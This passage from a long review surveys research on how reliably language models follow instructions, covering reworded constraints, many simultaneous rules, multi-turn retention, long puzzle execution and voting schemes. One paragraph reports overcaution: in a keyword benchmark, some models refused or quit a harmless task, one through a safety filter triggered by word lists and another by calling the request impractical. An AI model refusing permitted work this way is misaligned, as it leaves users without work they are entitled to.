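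The effect also depends on the requirement. When models had to use a keyword exactly once, a rule similar to the mug prompt's rule about "steel", average compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive wording to 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. The models usually failed by leaving the keyword out, perhaps because they treated the instruction as a ban on the word. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance fell only from 89.4% to 80.6%. When the reply had to be pure JSON with a fixed set of keys, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% against 13.1%. These JSON scores are far below the near-perfect ones that Purpura and colleagues measured. The check here was strict about the entire reply, and most of the failing replies couldn't be read as JSON by a program.

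Wording also changes which model scores highest. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain wording, at 80.7%. With "Use no word count except *N*", it scored 24.0% and came fifth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 41.7%. Of the pairs of models that had a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. A leaderboard that states each constraint in only one way therefore partly measures how well each model follows that wording.

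### Do the reworded prompts really mean the same?

If some wordings don't clearly require exactly *N* words, some of these failures are due to the prompt rather than the model. Zhan and colleagues asked five people to read six of the wordings, with all four target lengths, and judge whether each one required exactly *N* words. All five always said yes for the plain wording and for "Your answer should have no length other than *N* words". Yet models complied with the second wording 12.2 points less often than with the plain one. This is the study's best evidence that models fail to follow instructions that readers find clear.

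The other results are a little less secure. In 90% of their judgements, annotators read "Use no word count except *N*" as requiring exactly *N* words. That leaves some room for ambiguity, though hardly enough to explain a fall of 30.5 points. Few people would write that sentence, either. The annotators didn't judge "Do not use more or fewer than *N* words", but it is hard to read it as anything other than a request for exactly *N* words. There were only five annotators, and a larger group might have disagreed more.

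Several of the models tested were small or old, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the 49.5% average for "exactly *N* words" is a poor guide to what the best models can do with reasoning on. The comparison between wordings is more informative because each model's settings stayed the same throughout.

In IFEval++, only the reworded variants are meant to keep the original prompt's meaning. Other variants change the requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is usually harder because a reply can now be too long. The fairest estimate of how much wording affects GPT-5 is therefore the fall from 95.9% to 90.4% when three rewordings are added to the original prompt. The fall to 78.4% also includes the effect of changing the requirement.

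### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A single test can also combine repeated attempts with related prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in 136 families of four. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, began with embarrassing mistakes by language models that people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts of the same kinds. Each family started from one prompt that had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

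One study tested 18 models on families of related prompts. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, a lenient measure that requires only one success. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, a strict measure that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and across the prompts in a family, so they fell short on about one family in seven. The best model scored 92.4% on the strict measure, but some others did much worse. The lowest strict score among 12 representative models was 18.6%, although all 12 scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure.

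These results suggest that the models usually have the ability the questions require but don't use it every time. They are limited evidence about instruction following, because most of the questions test something else.

The exam tests instruction following in a category called "Constraint Satisfaction", which has 13 families and 52 prompts, about a tenth of the exam. These prompts contain formatting rules and prohibitions that go against what a model would normally write. Another eight families require the model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule. These also test execution, since the prompt supplies the steps.

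Many other prompts test perception. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. A model that answers "five" instead of "four" has understood the instruction and tried to follow it, but misread the picture. The example in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* tests both perception and instruction following. It shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. A program could check the semicolons like any IFEval constraint, but the model has to see the sign correctly to get the colours right.

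Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning also helped far less than on text. All other categories, including constraints, arithmetic and common sense, account for the remaining 27%. The gap between 92.4% and 100% is therefore a fairly poor estimate of how often a model would break the shop owner's rules. Scores for the 13 constraint families alone would be a better estimate, but with so few families, one chance failure would move the result by several points.

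The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. The filter is still fairly mild, because each prompt had 20 chances to produce an error. If every model answered a prompt correctly 97% of the time, the prompt would still have a 46% chance of being kept. So the filter mainly removed questions that models almost never miss.

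The researchers wrote these prompts in May and June 2026, and Google reports that models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release in November. Developers can't easily prepare for most of the exam, because only about a fifth of the prompts are public. Google, which makes some of the models that the exam ranks, is running a competition until 15 December to find everyday questions that current models get wrong. If such questions are added to the exam, scores could fall without any model becoming less reliable.

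## What happens when many instructions apply at once?

The mug prompt has three constraints, but a shop with a style guide might add a title, two bullet points, a minimum length and a list of banned words. In experiments with up to a dozen simple instructions, the multiplication rule roughly predicted how often a model obeyed them all. The rule is much less useful when following one instruction makes another harder to follow, or when instructions have to be worked out together.

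### Up to a dozen instructions

Harada and colleagues ran the test mentioned earlier on the ManyIFEval benchmark. They took 216 writing tasks and 15 instruction types from IFEval and gave each task one to ten instructions that didn't contradict each other. The task stays the same as instructions are added, so a falling score can't be due to harder tasks.

The table compares two simple predictions with the measured results. The first is a model's success rate when given a single instruction, raised to the tenth power. The second is its average success rate per instruction when given all ten together, also raised to the tenth power.

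| Model | One instruction alone | Predicted for ten | Each instruction among ten | Predicted for ten | All ten obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

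As the average errors given earlier suggest, only the second prediction is close. It tends to be slightly high, as we'd expect even if failures were independent, because instructions differ in difficulty. For example, if two instructions succeed independently 90% and 50% of the time, both succeed 45% of the time, while squaring their average success rate gives 49%.

Models differ mainly in how much adding instructions lowers their success rate on each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o had almost the same IFEval scores, 84.1 and 84.3, but when given ten instructions at once, GPT-4o followed all of them about ten times as often as Qwen2.5-72B.

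Harada and colleagues suggested two reasons why failures are roughly independent in an earlier paper in Japanese, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (2025). They had already removed conflicting combinations of instructions, and few instructions matter at any one token. A rule about variable names, for instance, matters only when the model names a variable.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, many of them newer, on prompts with up to 12 constraints from 36 types. Some of these constraints are much harder than IFEval's. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

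On average, the models obeyed a single constraint 71% of the time. Each added constraint cut the success rate per constraint by about 8% of its previous value, so the rate was 41% with eight constraints. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven constraints it obeyed all of them in fewer than half of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

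In Vasileva's study, the models obeyed all eight constraints 5.7% of the time. If they had a 41% chance of obeying each constraint independently, that rate would be less than 0.1%. Most of the difference probably comes from averaging over very unequal models. If two of the 15 models succeeded 40% of the time and the other 13 never did, the average would be 5.3%.

A better test of independence is whether failures on two constraints tend to occur in the same reply. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together, Vasileva found an average of 0.067. The remaining link comes from features that constraints share. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number. But in an earlier version of Vasileva's paper, the figure was 0.89 for a task in which models selected items from an image. A model that misread the image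 tended to break many constraints at once.

### Hundreds or thousands of keywords

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, tested far more instructions, all of the same kind. Each prompt asked for a business report and listed 10 to 500 words that had to appear in it exactly as written, such as "customer" and "revenue". A program counted how many appeared. When given 500 words, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them, or about 340.

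Accuracy declined in three ways as the number of keywords grew. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain number, then deteriorated quickly and became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy at a steady rate. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout decayed exponentially, with the steepest losses early on.

A word's position in the list also mattered, but only for lists of intermediate length. According to the literature review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), when there were 150 to 200 keywords, models omitted words from the last third of the list noticeably more often than words from the first third. With only a few keywords, or with close to 500, the two omission rates were similar. The result for short lists agrees with Vasileva, who found that position had almost no effect with 12 or fewer constraints.

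The original test is too easy for newer models. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, describes a May 2026 rerun in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Arize first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves, differing by up to about 10 percentage points at 500 keywords. The newer models scored 100% at 500, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

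| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of keywords up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000, then little or no report because reasoning used up the output limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of the keywords at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | First losses at about 750, and nearly half of the keywords missing at 2,000 |

Some failures were refusals or early stops, which had little to do with losing track of instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words in the list, and Arize had to remove suspicious words and retry. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through with a message that the request was impractical. The sample was also small, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in the whole project.

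GPT-5.5 can handle 5,000 keywords but not seven of Vasileva's constraints, partly because of how the tests are scored. A score of 99% at 5,000 keywords leaves about 50 missing, so the report would fail if it had to contain them all. The constraints also differ. Once a model has included "revenue" anywhere in a report, nothing it writes later can undo that, whereas it can break a rule such as "exactly three paragraphs" at any point until the reply ends. In Vasileva's tests, adding constraints reduced compliance with rules about structure twice as much as with rules about words.

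Kutomanov's own experiment removes most of these complications. GPT-4o mini received meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The rules can't conflict, and each has one right result. The model could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, or about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. So accuracy falls as the number of rules grows, even when they don't conflict. The model dates from 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence of what current models can do.

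### Instructions that compete

Two instructions can be compatible and still make each other harder to follow. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call this a soft conflict and give the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating a word. They wrote prompts with two to ten instructions and filtered out contradictions. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the instructions in prompts with two and 66% in prompts with ten.

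The researchers designed a conflict score to find out how much of the fall comes from soft conflicts. For every pair of instructions in a prompt, the model answers the same request several times with only those two attached, and a program records how often the model breaks at least one. The score is the sum of these results over all ordered pairs, divided by the number of instructions.

The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. Elder and colleagues took this as a sign that inherent conflicts explain part of the decline, but most of the rise comes from the formula. A prompt with *k* instructions has *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs, so dividing by *k* gives a score that grows with *k* − 1 even if no pair becomes harder.

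| Number of instructions | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by *k* − 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The average pair of instructions is no harder to follow in a long prompt than in a short one. Its failure rate is also about what we would expect without any conflict. If the model follows each of two instructions 88% of the time independently, it breaks at least one of them 23% of the time. The average score is therefore little evidence that soft conflicts cause the decline.

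The score might still identify difficult prompts. Among prompts with ten instructions, those with higher scores tended to have a smaller share of instructions obeyed after the model revised its replies (correlation −0.37). However, an instruction that is hard on its own fails in every pair it belongs to, so it raises the score even if it conflicts with no other instruction. A better score would subtract the failures that each instruction causes alone.

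The clearest example of competition between instructions comes from Harada and colleagues' other benchmark, StyleMBPP, which pairs short Python problems with up to six style rules, such as including the MIT License notice and keeping every line to 79 characters or fewer. GPT-4o followed all six rules 68% of the time, which matches the product of its success rates on each rule alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed all six 1% of the time. It kept to the line limit in 97% of replies when that was the only rule, but in 2% when the other five were present.

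The licence notice is a plausible cause, because a model that copies the notice's long sentences without breaking them up will exceed the limit. Harada and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the rules are compatible, and a user who had tested each one separately would have had no warning of the problem.

### Rules that need a joint solution

Some instructions can't be handled one at a time. Suppose the shop owner asks for a rota in which Ana, Ben and Cleo each work one day from Monday to Wednesday. Ana can't work on Monday, Ben must work before Cleo, and Cleo can't work on Wednesday. There are six possible rotas:

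| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Ana not on Monday | Ben before Cleo | Cleo not on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | No | No | Yes |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Ben, Cleo, Ana** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | Yes | No | Yes |

Each rule allows at least three rotas, but only one satisfies them all. A model that fills in the days from left to right could start with Ben on Monday and Ana on Tuesday. Neither choice breaks a rule, but that leaves only Wednesday for Cleo, who can't work that day. Swapping Cleo with Ben fixes that but breaks the rule about their order. The model has to consider the whole week before it assigns Tuesday.

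If Ben also asks for Monday off, no valid rota exists, even though any two of the four rules are compatible. A score based on pairs of rules, like Elder and colleagues', would not reflect this conflict. They acknowledge this problem and give the example of limits on total words, number of sentences and words per sentence, which are harder to meet together than any two of them.

Surge AI, which produces training data, built a benchmark of such problems called ComplexConstraints. Its 75 prompts come from people such as restaurant managers, teachers and film producers. One asks for a weekly rota for an Indian restaurant with 18 interlocking constraints, including the languages staff speak, days off, and extra cover when new employees are in training. A language model grades each reply against 15 to 40 criteria.

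The top models score under 40%. This is presumably the share of prompts on which they meet every criterion, because Qwen3-4B, a small model, met 57.9% of individual criteria on similar prompts. Prompts average about 21 criteria. If failures were independent, a model that met each criterion 96% of the time would pass about 42% of prompts, so even the best models may make only a few mistakes per reply. But failures are unlikely to be independent here, since one wrong shift can break several rules.

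The scores also depend on skills other than carrying out explicit instructions. Some criteria are implicit. For example, if employees avoid pork for religious reasons, the model should keep them off pork preparation without being told. Missing such a requirement isn't a failure to follow an unambiguous instruction. The grading may also be inaccurate. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge replies to prompts with ten instructions, it passed 65.7% of them, while a program passed only 21.3% of the same replies. Surge AI's criteria are more specific, which should make its grading more accurate.

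### Instructions that must last a whole conversation

The shop owner might write "never use commas" at the start of a chat and expect the rule to hold an hour later. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* calls this instruction retention and tests it along with three other skills: using details the user gave earlier, revising a document over several turns, and staying consistent with previous replies. A language model grades only the final reply, using a yes-or-no question that a person wrote for that conversation. It agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when a model judge received the raw conversation instead.

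Scale AI kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed it, so every leading model initially scored below 50%. On the current leaderboard, which averages scores over the four skills, Muse Spark has 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, and the margins of error are wide enough that all three share first place. Retention may be harder than the average suggests, at least for small models. In Surge AI's testing, Qwen3-4B passed 41.1% of the benchmark overall but only 23.6% of the retention tests.

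Some evidence supports the obvious explanation, that the model loses track of old instructions. Kutomanov's review describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark in which requirements accumulate over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark with conversations of up to 50 turns, accuracy fell by more than 11% by the last turn with one constraint and by more than 38% with several.

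The gap between 11% and 38% suggests that the number of constraints matters as much as the length of the conversation. Surge AI's training results support this. After training on single prompts with many constraints, and no conversations, Qwen3-4B passed 45.7% of MultiChallenge's retention tests, nearly double its earlier score. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) found that loss of information can't fully explain the failures, because models reproduced earlier content well but still struggled to combine related instructions.

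### Standing rules for agents

Software agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with tools, usually work under a long system prompt that the user never sees. *AGENTIF* (2025) takes such prompts from real applications. They average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints, some of which apply only under certain conditions or restrict how the agent may use a tool. Kutomanov reports that even the best model tested obeyed fewer than 30% of these prompts in full. By the multiplication rule, we'd expect this from a model that obeys each of 12 constraints about 90% of the time. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a long prompt into subtasks with shorter instructions.

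Coding agents often get their standing rules from a file in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The file might require a certain indentation or forbid edits to part of the project. StyleMBPP is a small-scale version of this situation, and its results suggest that testing each rule separately can miss violations that occur when the rules are combined. Adding style rules hardly affected whether the code passed its functional tests, so a developer who checked only those tests would also have missed most of the violations.

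Evidence on longer lists is mixed. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Eliav that varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and their place in the prompt. By 80 rules, almost every reply from all five models broke at least one, regardless of format or placement. Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others. Arize argues that developers no longer need to keep skills files (reusable instructions for agents) under about 200 instructions, and that a file with 2,000 will probably work.

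Eliav's result is the safer guide if every rule matters. Arize tested whether models included keywords, which it concedes is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction. Unlike a keyword, which has to appear only once, a rule about line length applies to every line the agent writes.

### Steps in an unusual order

Instructions can also specify the order of the work. Reicin (2026) tested this in an undergraduate thesis, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, using reworded questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The model answers the questions in the order they appear in one version of the prompt and jumps between them out of sequence in the other. Both versions require the same knowledge, so a difference in performance reflects how well the model follows the order.

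Across six open models, jumping between questions reduced accuracy by up to 72%. Reicin attributes between 33% and 60% of the failures to mistakes in the order rather than wrong answers. In a second set of tests, with up to 300 questions per prompt, more structured prompts raised the share of questions attempted from about 21% to about 90%. Accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%, so most of the additional attempts were still wrong. Models did better when they wrote out their own route through the questions than when the prompt supplied one in the same format. If a user knows the right order in advance, the simplest solution is to list the steps in that order.

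## Can a model carry out a long plan that it has been given in full?

Listing the steps in the right order removes one source of failure, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that leading models failed at long puzzles even when the prompt contained the complete method. They tested models that think before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

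A program checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. The researchers then added the standard solution to the prompt as pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program. To move *n* discs, the solution moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the *n* − 1 discs from the spare peg onto the largest disc. Carrying out this procedure should take less work than inventing it, yet the models failed at about the same number of discs as before.

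Critics suggested that the models had already memorised this famous method, so the pseudocode added nothing. If so, the failures without pseudocode were also failures of execution. Shojaee and colleagues responded by testing a less familiar puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and again found that pseudocode made little difference. But their pseudocode for that puzzle describes a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it faithfully would have to work through many failed branches. The Tower of Hanoi is therefore the better test of execution, although even there the model has to turn a short recursive rule into hundreds of moves.

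### Which objections hold?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. But at Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 discs, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen also suggests that models stop early by choice, and cites one that wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. This doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded, because an answer cut short would still be correct up to where it stopped. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

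Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so output length can't be the whole explanation.

Lawsen's second objection is correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who can be left together. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles, and point out that models mostly failed with three or more pairs, when the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues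 used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. Its difficulty was finding one of the few valid solutions, so River Crossing is poor evidence about how well models carry out a plan they already have.

The third objection is that the models failed at execution, not reasoning. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models could evidently state the method, but a computer would run the program, so the result doesn't show that they could carry out the method themselves. The objection weakens the claim that models can't reason about the puzzle, but not the evidence of unreliable execution.

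A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden change in the model, either, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, a model would succeed 73% of the time with five discs, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. The data don't match a constant rate exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, and it sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs, even though it got past move 100 with ten.

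Models still failed when a tool kept track of the discs for them. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 with a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. The experiment had only one run per condition. The models also still had to choose every move, so a cleaner test of execution would leave them no choices to make.

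### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built such a test. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, the user supplies one word per turn. The model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The words are the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge required. With four entries from the researchers' example, the task looks like this:

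| Turn | Word | Its number | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

Turn accuracy measures whether the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. If the model answers 56 in the second turn and −8 in the third, the third update counts as correct for turn accuracy, but the run has failed because of an earlier mistake.

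The researchers gave this task to seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without thinking. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only looked up numbers or only added them, with no running total to maintain. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to lie in keeping a total up to date while doing something else.

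Roughly a tenth of the samples broke the required format. Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it wrote whole sums where only the answer was allowed. Sinha and colleagues say that format errors weren't the main cause of failure, but even a modest rate matters when one error ends the run.

Larger models followed the plan for longer, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking as size increased. This is surprising because the task requires no stored knowledge, and most of the smaller models could already do a single step. Neither family included more than four sizes, so the researchers didn't try to fit a formula to the trend. The trend also appeared when models could think and had to process ten words per turn.

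### The horizon formula

Horizon length is the number of steps a model can execute before its chance of a flawless run falls below a set level, *s*. By the multiplication rule, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* has a *p*^*H* chance of getting *H* steps right in a row. Setting this equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*H* ln *p* = ln *s*, so *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

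For *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising *p* to 0.999 increases it to 693. The table rounds each horizon to the nearest step.

| Chance of getting each step right | 50% chance of a flawless run | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 51 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 513 steps |

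Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, though the gain looks small on a benchmark of short questions. When *p* is close to 1, each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, even though it adds fewer percentage points of accuracy than the last (from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%). This is why Sinha and colleagues call diminishing returns an illusion. The table also shows how much a stricter standard shortens the horizon. At one error in 10,000 steps, a user who needs 95% of runs to be flawless can ask for only 513 steps.

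The formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the task, that each step succeeds or fails independently, and that any mistake ruins the task because the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues present it as an illustration, and their results contradict the assumption that *p* stays the same. Under the formula, a model that was right 99% of the time would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% or less per turn. It started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy per turn must have fallen during the task.

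### The effect of a model's own mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Turn accuracy scores only the update to the total, so a planted error doesn't automatically make the next answer count as wrong.

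Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a wrong total is a plausible continuation of a conversation full of wrong totals. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

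Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because until then its history contains no errors. It therefore doesn't shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, which depends only on flawless runs. It matters after that first mistake. For example, if an agent is updating a stock list in which some errors are tolerable, self-conditioning could turn one wrong entry into many.

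Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer was wrong. But Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to write out their working still did worse after planted errors. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained the Qwen3 models to get the right answer rather than to continue the text. Another is that the software deleted their earlier thinking from the conversation, so they worked on each turn afresh.

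In one experiment, non-thinking models lasted longer when they could see only the last few turns, which supports the second reason. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. *SKILL.state* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that follow long procedures. Its software keeps a structured record of the current state and discards the reasoning that led to it. This approach outperformed systems that replayed or compressed the history.

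Later studies suggest that thinking doesn't remove the effect in general. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that reasoning models were more likely to get a problem wrong after being shown failed attempts at it. Accuracy fell in both leading models and small open ones, though less in the leading models. In the Game of 24, in which the player combines numbers to make 24, new solutions resembled the failed ones in structure. Labelling the earlier attempt as incorrect didn't remove the effect.

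The difference may arise because a failed attempt at the same problem gives the model an approach to copy. In the running-sum task, each turn instead brings a new word, which the model can process without using the mistakes made with earlier words.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models writing code did 6.1 percentage points worse when they saw their own failed program, but no worse when they saw correct solutions to other problems. This helps rule out the possibility that any extra text is a distraction. Seeing a failed program did not hurt a model with seven billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues found that size doesn't help, but their models were continuing a sum, which is a different task from fixing a program.

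*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that errors earlier in a conversation can mislead models even on problems they initially answer with confidence. It tested this by correlating each model's accuracy on individual problems with and without the errors. After two wrong replies, the correlation was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so its accuracy on a problem without errors barely predicted its accuracy with them. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that they more consistently did well on the same problems with and without errors. These correlations don't show how much accuracy each model lost.

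### How many steps fit in one reply?

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked only for the final total. They looked for the largest number of words a model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, handled over 100, which fits theories that written working lets a model do more sequential computation.

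The last column below uses the horizon formula to convert each result into an average error rate per step.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's result is 18 times Gemini's, but both equivalent error rates are below 0.2%, so a test of single additions would hardly distinguish the two models. These rates are only a rough guide, because a thinking model can notice and fix a mistake before it answers. The lengths are imprecise because the researchers ran each leading model only 20 to 50 times. All four models date from 2025, and current ones can probably go further.

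A model could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so future models might learn to do well without executing the steps in sequence. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a second test that is harder to do in parallel, in which models multiplied a chain of two-by-two matrices (grids of numbers). Even the largest models couldn't multiply two matrices without thinking, but thinking let models multiply much longer chains.

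These lengths don't apply directly to other plans. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested models on finite-state machines, which are sets of rules that determine the next state from the current state and an action. Accuracy again fell as the procedure got longer. Models also did worse with many possible actions in each state than with many states and few actions. A long checklist with one option at each step may therefore be easier than a shorter one with many branches.

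### Can voting prevent the errors?

If a model's mistakes are random, it could reduce them by answering each step several times and keeping the most common answer. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B, sampling enough answers to use as many tokens as written working would have. Voting helped only slightly, far less than written working did. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gives the right answer, and such mistakes may be usual for a non-thinking model that has to process two words at once.

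Voting did much better in the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, a task of 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move in separate calls to the model, gave it only the information needed for that move, and kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. It also discarded replies with warning signs such as a broken format, because these were more likely to contain other errors.

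Suppose each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer. The right one then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the chance of completing the puzzle is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99%. Without voting, the chance of making even 1,000 correct moves in a row would be about 0.004%.

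The system succeeded partly because each vote was on one small decision, where the right answer was the most likely one. The short prompts also left out earlier mistakes. Someone must divide the task into suitable steps in advance, and Meyerson and colleagues leave it to others to automate this. For the Tower of Hanoi, a few lines of ordinary code would be cheaper and more reliable.

### Plans in the real world

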